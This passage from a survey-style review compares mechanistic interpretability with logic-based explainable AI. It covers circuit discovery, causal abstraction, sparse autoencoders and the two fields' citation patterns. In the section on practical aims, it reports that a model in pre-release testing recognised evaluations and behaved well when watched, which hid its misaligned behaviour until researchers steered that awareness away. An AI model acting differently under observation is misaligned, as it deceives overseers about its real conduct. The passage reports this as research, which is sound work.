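Patching by hand is slow, so Conmy and colleagues automated it with an algorithm called ACDC. It needs a second set of prompts, similar to the first but without the behaviour, to supply the replacement values. Starting at the output, it takes each edge in turn, patches it and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the full model. If G is the full model, H the part of it still in place and D the average difference between their predictions, ACDC removes an edge for good when

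D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher picks. On the task with the dates, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The loop closely resembles the deletion algorithm for abductive explanations, but that algorithm uses a solver to check every input, while ACDC averages over a sample. The order of removal can affect the result in both. For the input (1, 1, 1), with replacement values from (0, 0, 0), dropping the edge from h first leaves x1 as the entire neural circuit, while dropping the edge from x1 first leaves the part that runs through h. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order of the edges changed their findings. They also report that ACDC failed at some settings and that all the methods they tried were very sensitive to the choice of the second set of prompts.

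Patching every edge separately takes a lot of compute in a large model, so many researchers now use gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do no patching. They record activations and fit a regression that predicts each component's activation from those of a few earlier components. On networks with known neural circuits, this was about as accurate as the leading gradient methods and took much less compute. They ran it on models with up to 9 billion parameters. However, a regression finds which activations vary together, which is weaker evidence than changing one activation and observing the other.

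### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known neural circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 generated sentences. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher.

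The model has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues attributed most of this ability to 26 of them. Their account has three main steps:

- At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred.
- Other heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John".
- The "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

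They found the heads by path patching backwards from the output, using replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. They tested the descriptions of the heads separately. To check that name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

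To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the neural circuit with that head's mean output over the three-name sentences. The gap between the two names fell by 0.46, so the circuit's 26 heads retained 87 per cent of it. The researchers left the MLPs in place. Their account does not explain the MLPs, although the model could not do the task without the ones after the first layer.

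Wang and colleagues knew that a faithful neural circuit could still be incomplete. They imagined a model that runs two identical neural circuits and joins the results with an OR. Either circuit reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, so a researcher who has found one has no reason to look for the other. The small network has the same redundancy at (1, 1, 1), where x1 and h are each enough. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the gap between the names shrank by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these "backup" heads to the neural circuit.

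They then tested for completeness by removing the same heads from both the neural circuit and the full model. If the account left nothing out, the two should behave alike whichever heads were missing. There were too many combinations to try them all. Removing random combinations and whole classes of heads produced only small discrepancies. But when the researchers searched for combinations that produced large ones, building each combination one head at a time, they found a discrepancy of 3.09, nearly as large as the original gap, which showed that the account was incomplete.

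The account did predict a failure. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned her again, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, it did so 0.4 per cent of the time. They admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the heads.

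### Later tests of the same neural circuit

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test with small changes to the method and got very different scores from the original 87 per cent. When they patched edges instead of whole heads, which matches the original hypothesis more closely, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the neural circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other reasonable combinations of methods gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

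The score also depended on whether the gaps were averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the neural circuit's gaps are 3.6 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives 4.6/4.1, or 112 per cent. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 90 and 1,000, which average 545 per cent. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, which conceals how much single prompts differ. On some prompts the score was tens of thousands of per cent, and on many it was far from the average. Miller and colleagues concluded that the neural circuit does the task faithfully on average but not for many individual sentences. They urged researchers to report the worst case too, a request familiar in logic-based explainable AI. They also compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same method.

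Other researchers changed the prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports a more favorable result. When the indirect object appeared two or three times in a sentence, GPT-2 small used the same heads in the same roles, plus some extra input edges. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate neural circuit for every prompt and found that the circuits fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended heavily on the order of the names, and the heads received different signals in different clusters.

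These findings are compatible, since the same heads can take part while passing different information to each other. But they suggest that the 2022 neural circuit was an average over several mechanisms, and that the 15 sentence templates used to study it were too few to reveal this.

### Causal abstraction

A high faithfulness score indicates that the chosen components are enough to produce the behaviour, but the researcher's explanation of those components could still be wrong. Causal abstraction is the field's main attempt to define when such an explanation is true. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

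The researcher writes her hypothesis as an algorithm with named intermediate variables. She then assigns each variable its own group of network components, along with a rule τ that translates their activations into values of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(state of the network after I) = state of the algorithm after I*

for every permitted intervention I, where I* is the matching intervention on the algorithm. In other words, it makes no difference whether she intervenes on the network and then translates, or translates and then intervenes on the algorithm.

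One hypothesis is that the small network first computes A = x2 AND x3 and then x1 OR A, with A assigned to h. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on (0, 0, 1) but setting h to 1, the value it has on (1, 1, 1). The network then outputs 1, as does the algorithm when A is changed in the same way. The network and the algorithm give the same output for all 64 such pairs of inputs.

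A rival hypothesis is that the network computes P = x1 OR x2 and Q = x1 OR x3 and then joins them with an AND. Both algorithms compute f, so no formal explanation of the predictions could distinguish them, but an interchange intervention can. Suppose she assigns h to P and runs the rival algorithm and the network on (0, 0, 1), with the intermediate value taken from (1, 0, 0). The algorithm outputs 1 and the network outputs 0, so h does not play the role of P. Changing the translation rule would not help, because h is 0 on both (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), while P is 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

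The definition covers every permitted intervention, so a proof that it holds would be a guarantee for all of them. Geiger and colleagues point out that abstract interpretation, a technique from the 1970s for analysing computer programs, is a special case of their theory. In theory, then, mechanistic interpretability and formal methods are quite close on this point.

In practice, researchers try a sample of interventions and report how often the network and the algorithm agree, which is called interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, which requires the researcher to choose a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions and a way to summarise the results, such as an average. They mention an earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues that uses the largest discrepancy instead, and so describes the worst case.

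The translation rule turned out to be a weak point. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the rule can be. They demonstrated this on the indirect-object task with language models whose weights were still random. These models can't do the task, yet with a flexible enough rule the match reached 100 per cent accuracy, which came from the rule although researchers would have credited it to the model.

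Allowing only linear rules removes the problem, but the method then depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends causal abstraction, notes that nobody has yet found a causal variable represented non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that some concepts are not linear. The assumption has not yet been settled empirically, so a high accuracy score is only as reliable as the assumption.

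### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more learned features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in its activations. These directions overlap, but the features interfere little with each other as long as only a few are active at a time.

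A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to recover those directions. It turns a list of activations a into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild a from z:

z = σ(Wa + b), â = Vz + c.

Here W, V, b and c are weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU. Training minimises the squared error between a and â plus a penalty that keeps z sparse. Each entry of z is a candidate learned feature. Researchers name it after looking at the texts that activate it most, for example "related to sports", and can then patch it like any other component. Anthropic uses related tools to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches its answer to a single prompt.

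By 2024 this was the most popular way to break a language model into parts, but the rebuilt activations are only approximate. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The entries also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text usually had no entry that represented refusing a harmful request well, while those trained on chats did.

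It is harder to tell whether the entries correspond to anything the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the true features.

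They then turned to real activations and compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed the directions or the activation patterns at random. The random versions scored almost as well:

| Test | Random version | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the entries | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing behaviour by editing entries | 0.73 | 0.72 |

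This doesn't prove that trained autoencoders find nothing real. It does mean that the usual tests could not have told us if they hadn't.

### The turn towards practical aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed by the results. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. Results on removing knowledge from a model were also poor. The team still finds autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal trained into a model, but it decided that the method did not justify the effort the field was putting into it.

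The team also gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers knock out a component, other components compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small, so patching rarely gives a clear result. The behaviours that now worry safety researchers also involve large models that reason at length and use tools. The team now starts from a safety problem, finds a measurable proxy task on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. These include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training probes (small classifiers that detect a concept in the activations), and steering, which means adding a direction to the activations or subtracting one.

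Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, which raised the rate to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and the researchers did not need to understand much else about the model. The experiment showed that the 0 per cent was misleading, but the true rate remained unknown because the steering only partly removed the awareness.

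*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. Google DeepMind does not call for an end to ambitious reverse engineering and concedes that it might succeed with more time. Critics of the change replied that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have named their uses in advance. Work on neural circuits has continued, as 2026 papers by Franco and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues show, though on models far smaller than those companies now sell.

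Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, had already lowered his expectations by the summer of 2025. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, described the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead". Nanda saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the "robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

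## Who works in each field, where they publish and whom they cite

The people who most want such guarantees work mainly in university computer science departments, and many of them studied solvers or verification before they turned to machine learning. Mechanistic interpretability depends much more on companies and non-profit organisations. The two fields also have different funders and publishing habits, and papers in one rarely cited papers in the other before 2025.

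### Solver researchers and science grants

Two teams started logic-based explainable AI independently, according to Marques-Silva, and each used tools it already had. In 1996 he and Karem Sakallah had presented GRASP, a SAT solver that analyses each dead end in its search and records a new constraint to avoid repeating the mistake. Modern solvers use the same idea and routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. Darwiche, on the other team, specialised in knowledge compilation.

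Other groups followed. In France, Gilles Audemard, Pierre Marquis and their colleagues have worked mainly on decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Guy Katz's group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem came from neural network verification, where Katz and others had shown in 2017 how to verify ReLU networks exactly. Pablo Barceló and his co-authors came from complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), they treat one type of model as more interpretable than another if explanations of its predictions are easier to compute.

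Of the papers on logic-based explanation cited in Marques-Silva's 2024 survey, twelve appeared at AAAI and six at IJCAI, two large conferences on artificial intelligence in general. Four appeared at KR, a smaller conference on knowledge representation, and four at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Some papers appear at conferences on verification tools. In 2023 Marques-Silva and his colleagues had a paper at TACAS, which covers tools for analysing software and other systems. Katz's group published there the same year, and also at FMCAD, a conference on formal methods in hardware design. Marques-Silva is an author of 52 of the survey's 132 references, so these figures describe his circle better than the field as a whole. Katz's group, for one, has since moved largely to machine learning conferences.

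Public science funders provide most of the money. ICREA, a foundation that pays for senior research posts in Catalonia, supported the 2024 survey. Marques-Silva notes that the European Research Council did not fund the research, but the council does fund Katz's group, which also has a grant from the Israeli Science Foundation. Barceló and his co-author Jorge Pérez had a grant from Fondecyt, Chile's national research fund.

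Newcomers seem to enter as students or collaborators of an established group, although the only evidence for this is author lists. Marques-Silva thanks 13 colleagues by name in his survey, and 11 of them are his co-authors on papers in its references. In Jerusalem, Shahaf Bassan published on formal explanations with Katz in 2023 and has kept working with him since.

### Company research, forums and safety grants

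The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, and their affiliations are a fair guide to the main groups in mechanistic interpretability. Six were at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Several others belonged to small organisations such as EleutherAI, FAR AI, Timaeus and Goodfire. Only nine listed a university, and those universities included MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv. Apollo compiled the review on behalf of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

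According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the people who formed the mechanistic interpretability community came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Many joined because of arguments that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding them better could reduce the danger. Since 2021, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme in AI safety research, has been a common way into the field. Joseph Miller, whose tests of faithfulness scores gave varied results, listed MATS as his affiliation in the 2025 review. Student societies at leading universities also hold discussions of existential risk and mechanistic interpretability. In 2024, Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech remarked that the field was the one that most excited researchers who had not yet started a PhD.

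At first, mechanistic interpretability researchers published mostly outside conventional venues. The Circuits thread ran in Distill until April 2021, and its successor at Anthropic, the Transformer Circuits thread, appeared on its own website. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023, most other work appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two discussion sites popular with AI safety researchers, or circulated on Discord and Slack and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the safety community opposed publishing at all because they thought the findings could help others build more dangerous systems.

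Conference papers became more common in 2023, when Wang and colleagues presented their neural circuit for identifying indirect objects at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and Conmy and colleagues presented ACDC at NeurIPS. The field held its own workshops at ICML, another large machine learning conference, in 2024 and at NeurIPS in 2025. Four of the seven organisers of the ICML workshop also co-wrote the 2025 review, so the group of leading researchers is fairly small here too.

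Mechanistic interpretability researchers still cite forum posts and online articles. In one stretch of 80 references in the review by Sharkey and colleagues, ten are posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, three are Distill articles and two belong to the Transformer Circuits thread. Marques-Silva's 132 references on logic-based explainable AI include no forum posts. Companies also strongly influence what mechanistic interpretability researchers study. After Anthropic reported promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, Anthropic and others quickly followed up, and a year later Saphra and Wiegreffe cited 11 of these follow-up studies.

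Companies pay for much of the research in mechanistic interpretability by employing the researchers. Outside companies, philanthropic funders matter more than science councils. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, have given millions of dollars in grants for this research. They name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

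### Counting the references

The early landmark papers are little help in judging whether researchers in the two fields read each other's work. Shih and colleagues and Ignatiev and colleagues published their first papers on logic-based explanation in 2018, before mechanistic interpretability existed, so they could not have cited it. Papers from 2024 or later are a fairer test, because by then researchers in each field could draw on several years of work from the other.

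The table covers four of these, including the surveys by Marques-Silva and by Sharkey and colleagues. The other two come from researchers with some interest in both fields. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the philosophy of science to set out what makes a good mechanistic explanation. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use neural network verification to search for neural circuits.

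The count classifies each reference by its subject:

- A work belongs to logic-based explainable AI if it defines explanations of predictions in logic, computes them with a guarantee, or studies how hard they are to compute.
- A work belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it tries to work out a trained network's computation from its weights and activations, or develops theory or methods for doing so.
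- Work on feature attribution, on verification or on causality in general belongs to neither.

In their history, Saphra and Wiegreffe instead classify papers by the lead authors' background and professional networks. That suits a history of a community, but the count here is meant to test whether people in different networks read each other's work, and classifying papers that way would assume part of the answer.

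The last column leaves out one paper because it fits both descriptions. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies complexity theory to the search for neural circuits.

| Paper | Field | References examined | From the other field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marques-Silva, 2024 survey | logic-based | all 132 | 0 |
| Sharkey and colleagues | mechanistic | 80 in a row, Burns to Fu | 0 |
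| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | mechanistic | all 101 | 1 |
| Hadad and colleagues | logic-based | all 36 in the related-work section | 23 |

This sample is very small. It includes the last two papers because they cross between the fields, so they don't show how common crossing is. Estimating a citation rate for either field would take a study of the citation network across thousands of papers.

A few entries are also debatable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the theoretical paper "Auditing Local Explanations is Hard", and a looser rule would raise their count from one to two. Marques-Silva cites "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", a 2013 paper that became famous for showing that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, but that also examined what individual units respond to. Marques-Silva cites it for the first finding, while Sharkey and colleagues list it among the early attempts to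 interpret single neurons. It counts for neither field here because it is older than both.

Even so, the two zeros are informative. Marques-Silva's survey cites work from as late as May 2024, four years after the Circuits thread began, and discusses at length how hard neural networks are to explain. The 80 references from Sharkey and colleagues run alphabetically through the letter D and include no paper by Darwiche. Their introduction describes earlier methods for explaining single decisions, but it names only attribution methods such as LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. The main text of Saphra and Wiegreffe's history cites no logic-based work either, though this is less surprising in a history of research on language models.

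The fields share some reading. Marques-Silva, Barceló and his co-authors, Sharkey and colleagues, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi all cite Zachary Lipton's essay "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", in which he complained that researchers used the word "interpretability" without agreeing on what it meant.

The two fields have also shared a conference. The AAAI 2019 proceedings contain a paper by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva on abduction-based explanations and one by Shih, Choi and Darwiche on compiling classifiers. They also contain Dalvi and colleagues' study of individual neurons in language models, and a paper by Beckers and Halpern that became part of the theory behind causal abstraction. Marques-Silva's survey cites the first two papers but not the other two. Sharkey and colleagues cite the neuron study, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Beckers and Halpern.

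### The papers that cross over

The earliest link in this record came from outside both fields. Federico Adolfi works at a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt and at the University of Bristol, while Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham are in computer science departments, at Goethe University Frankfurt and Memorial University of Newfoundland. Their 2024 paper on the theoretical limits of reverse-engineering neural networks appeared in the proceedings of a cognitive science conference. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), a position paper with funding from the Frankfurt institute's foundation, cited it that June. The position paper also cites Conmy and colleagues' work on ACDC and two complexity theory textbooks that Barceló and his co-authors had used in 2020.

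In October 2024 Adolfi and colleagues released their longer paper on neural circuits, which appeared at ICLR the following year. The problem came from mechanistic interpretability, but the mathematics was already familiar to researchers like Barceló. Formal researchers soon began to cite it:

- Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study how hard it is to explain models that combine the votes of several smaller ones. They name Adolfi and colleagues among recent studies of the complexity of interpretability, next to Barceló's group.
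- Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, turn to models that treat each input feature separately and add up the results. They cite the work as evidence that neural networks are hard to explain.
- Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, cite it for the point that the difficulty remains even in very simple networks.

These passages treat Adolfi and colleagues' work as complexity theory and place it in a line of research on explaining predictions. A reader could follow the argument without knowing what a neural circuit is. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) also lists the work alongside papers by Barceló's and Katz's groups.

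Hadad and colleagues engage much more directly with the mechanistic literature. They take one of their definitions of a minimal neural circuit from Adolfi and colleagues, but their related-work section also covers 16 papers on finding neural circuits and seven on the theory of mechanistic interpretability, compared with six on formal explanations. They present their paper as the first to use neural network verification to search for neural circuits. It appeared at ICLR in 2026, nearly six years after the first essay of the Circuits thread.

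Citations in the other direction are rarer. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), a mechanistic study, cites Adolfi and colleagues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the same paper to support the claim that finding neural circuits is computationally hard and that algorithms usually only approximate the answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite only one work from the formal side, a 2024 paper by Bassan, Amir and Katz about the complexity of explaining single predictions and whole models. They cite it for neither of these results but in a passage about unification, the idea that a good explanation covers many phenomena with the same few principles. Their argument would be much the same without the citation.

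Jaburi was also closer to formal methods than most mechanistic researchers. He has worked on compact proofs, in which researchers use their understanding of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. This work began within mechanistic interpretability, so the count includes it as mechanistic, although its aim would be familiar to researchers in the formal field. Jaburi and Ayonrinde, who was then at the UK AI Security Institute, had a safety grant from the Foresight Institute, a typical funder of mechanistic research.

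Some people in the two fields were already in contact through other work. Max Tegmark, who co-organised the ICML workshop and co-wrote the 2025 review, also co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), a proposal for AI systems with formal safety guarantees. His co-authors included Clark Barrett, who had helped develop VeriX, a method that uses verification to compute explanations of neural networks' predictions. Sharkey and colleagues cite the proposal.

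Citations between the two fields therefore began in 2024, and most are from formal papers to mechanistic interpretability papers. Bassan and Katz co-wrote four of the formal papers that cite Adolfi and colleagues, including the one by Hadad and colleagues, as well as the formal paper that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite. Without the work of this one group in Jerusalem, the sample would contain no direct citations between the two fields.

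## The view that separate communities kept the fields apart

The simplest explanation for so few citations is that the two groups rarely met. A solver researcher who published at AAAI and a newcomer to AI safety who posted on LessWrong had different teachers and different readers, so neither was likely to hear of the other's work. If this is right, the methods need not be incompatible, or even very different. The best evidence for this explanation is that mechanistic researchers also largely overlooked a third group, which had studied the insides of language models earlier and with nearly the same methods.

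### The people already working on language models

The third group came from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its interpretability research back to 2016, when people began to examine what neural networks had learned about grammar. In 2018 these researchers started a workshop, BlackBoxNLP, which immediately became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. Two years later the ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference.

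Much of their work would look familiar to a mechanistic researcher today. They trained probes to find out what each layer represented, looked for single neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax, and often changed activations to check whether a neuron mattered. Two groups were the first to apply activation patching to neural networks, in 2020. In his popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda credited the technique to a paper from 2022. He also classed patching as mechanistic but classed that paper, which used patching, as not mechanistic.

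Saphra and Wiegreffe call the split a historical accident. In 2020, "machine learning" mostly meant work on images. More than three times as many papers at that year's ICML cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Interpretability for images mostly meant saliency maps, so the Circuits thread departed from the usual approach. In 2021, several of its researchers turned to language models, where others had been pursuing similar aims for about five years.

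The newcomers who followed them, many drawn by worries about advanced AI, mostly came from outside NLP and kept to their own forums until mid-2023. Their tutorials tended to begin the history of the subject in 2021 or 2022. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

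The complaints began when mechanistic researchers started publishing at conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, wrote that one 2023 paper had ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

The separation affected research as well as credit. By 2019 NLP researchers had learned that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They had also argued about how powerful a probe could be before it learned the task itself instead of showing what the network had learned. Both problems came back in mechanistic interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues reported only in 2026 that partly random sparse autoencoders score almost as well as trained ones, and Sutter and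 colleagues showed in 2025 that a flexible enough translation rule can match any algorithm to any network. People who remembered the arguments about probes would probably have asked for controls for these problems earlier.

Some mechanistic interpretability research was new. NLP researchers had described attention heads one at a time, while Anthropic's work on induction heads explained how heads in different layers combine. Given the text "ABABA", induction heads attend to what followed an earlier "A" and predict "B". This result excited NLP researchers.

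Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the NLP side, and much of their evidence for the quarrel is social media posts. But they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda, and report that Nanda conceded one of their main points, that mechanistic researchers had not made much effort to reach the specialised NLP venues.

### How the two language-model groups came together

Relations improved fairly quickly. BlackBoxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, and mechanistic workshops invited established NLP researchers to speak. Many NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the incentives for doing so included free pizza, grants and keen students.

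The label became vague as a result. It can now mean research on causal mechanisms inside a network, any research on a network's internals, the work of one particular community, or all interpretability research. Andreas wrote in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to lie mainly in the authors' "social network".

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a later survey from outside both groups, similarly describes a clash over rediscovered methods, followed by a productive dialogue. It notes that many people now class probing as a mechanistic method, although probing is much older than the name "mechanistic interpretability". In August 2025, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire brought academic and industry researchers together to discuss the next five years of interpretability. Potts published his contribution, *Assessing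 skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), in advance. Two years earlier, a commenter on the Alignment Forum had named his work with Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard on causal abstraction as research that the safety community was neglecting.

So two groups that studied the same language models with the same tools could go for years without much contact, even with no technical difference to keep them apart. Such a separation could happen more easily between people who worked on SAT solvers and people who worked on GPT-2.

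### Casper's critique

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT and an interpretability researcher, made a broader complaint in a series of forum posts in early 2023. He wrote that people in the AI safety interpretability community often advised junior researchers to spend little time on the literature and start projects. *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey of over 300 works that he co-wrote, gives some idea of what they would miss. Only one of its 21 subsections was about neural circuits, and only four drew significantly on work from the safety community.

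Casper also accused the community of renaming known ideas. Its members called a neuron "polysemantic" if it responded to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, and explained this by superposition. Other researchers had studied nearly the same problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement", and had developed many ways to reduce it. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he gave the example of softmax linear units, which Anthropic had introduced in 2022. They make the neurons in a layer compete to be active, so that each is more likely to stand for one thing. Disentanglement researchers had already used such competition for this purpose, along with other, quite different methods.

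The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that Anthropic's paper mentioned this kind of competition by its usual name, lateral inhibition, and that one of the original papers on polysemantic neurons discussed disentanglement. Casper agreed that the citations existed, but he was concerned about what circulated in the community afterwards. People who mainly read Anthropic's papers would hear a lot about Anthropic's remedy and little about the others. He said he was "a victim of this effect" too, because nobody can read all of machine learning.

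That claim is modest and hard to measure. It suggests that citation counts can miss some of the isolation, since a paper can cite a work without that work influencing the paper's readers. Logic-based explanation was more isolated than disentanglement, because mechanistic papers rarely cited it at all.

### Mechanisms as programs

One of Casper's examples bears directly on formal methods. He divided mechanistic research into two steps, generating a hypothesis about what a network computes and testing it. Patching helps mostly with testing. He thought generating the hypothesis was much harder, and that computer scientists had been working on versions of that problem for decades. In program synthesis and program induction, software constructs a program from a specification or from examples of what it should do. In programming language translation, software rewrites an existing program in another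 language. Explaining a network from its inputs and outputs resembles synthesis, and explaining it from its weights resembles translation.

Many synthesis tools use solvers, in a loop that resembles the search for a smallest abductive explanation. Suppose the target is the function f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3). The tool builds programs from AND and OR, and always proposes one of the shortest that fit the examples so far:

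| Proposed program | Counterexample from the solver | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| x2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| x3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| x2 AND x3 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| x1 OR (x2 AND x3) | none | |

The last program is provably right for all eight inputs, but so is (x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3). A researcher has to look inside a network to tell which of the two it resembles, so translation is the closer comparison for mechanistic work.

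The comparison also suggests why the work is hard to scale. There are 256 yes-or-no functions of three yes-or-no inputs and more than four billion of five. Casper pointed out that synthesis tools struggled with large problems and that even translation between Python and Java was only partly automatic, although language models now translate ordinary code well. He also thought the difficulty was real because mechanistic researchers had avoided it by choosing tasks so simple that a person could guess the program and no neural network was needed.

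He recommended that they turn to existing work on extracting decision trees from neural networks and converting networks into short programs. Anyone who took this advice would have been working on problems close to those of logic-based explainable AI, because decision trees are among the models for which Marques-Silva lists fast algorithms for computing abductive explanations. Researchers could have made this connection by early 2023, but junior researchers were hearing that they could skip the literature it depended on.

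### Replies to Casper

Several commenters welcomed the critique, and one said that research on how AI systems learn human values had the same problem. Others thought Casper had overstated his case. One replied that mechanistic interpretability might need program synthesis, but that this was far from obvious, and that "reinventing" was much too strong a word for failing to notice a resemblance. The same commenter defended toy problems, which have often led scientists to theories that later worked on real ones. Casper accepted the general point but answered that about six years of work on neural circuits had shown no clear trend towards useful engineering.

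Another reader pointed to earlier posts that compared mechanistic interpretability with program synthesis. Casper, who comments as scasper, replied that those posts drew analogies but offered no methods. The posts weaken his claim that the community had failed to see the connection, which leaves his complaint that nobody had acted on it.

Another objection was that reinvention can be good. People don't see all the consequences of what they already know, so describing an old idea in a new way may reveal something. scasper did not oppose productive reframing in general, but wrote that the new vocabulary around superposition had caused "generational confusion" and asked for an example of what anyone had gained from it.

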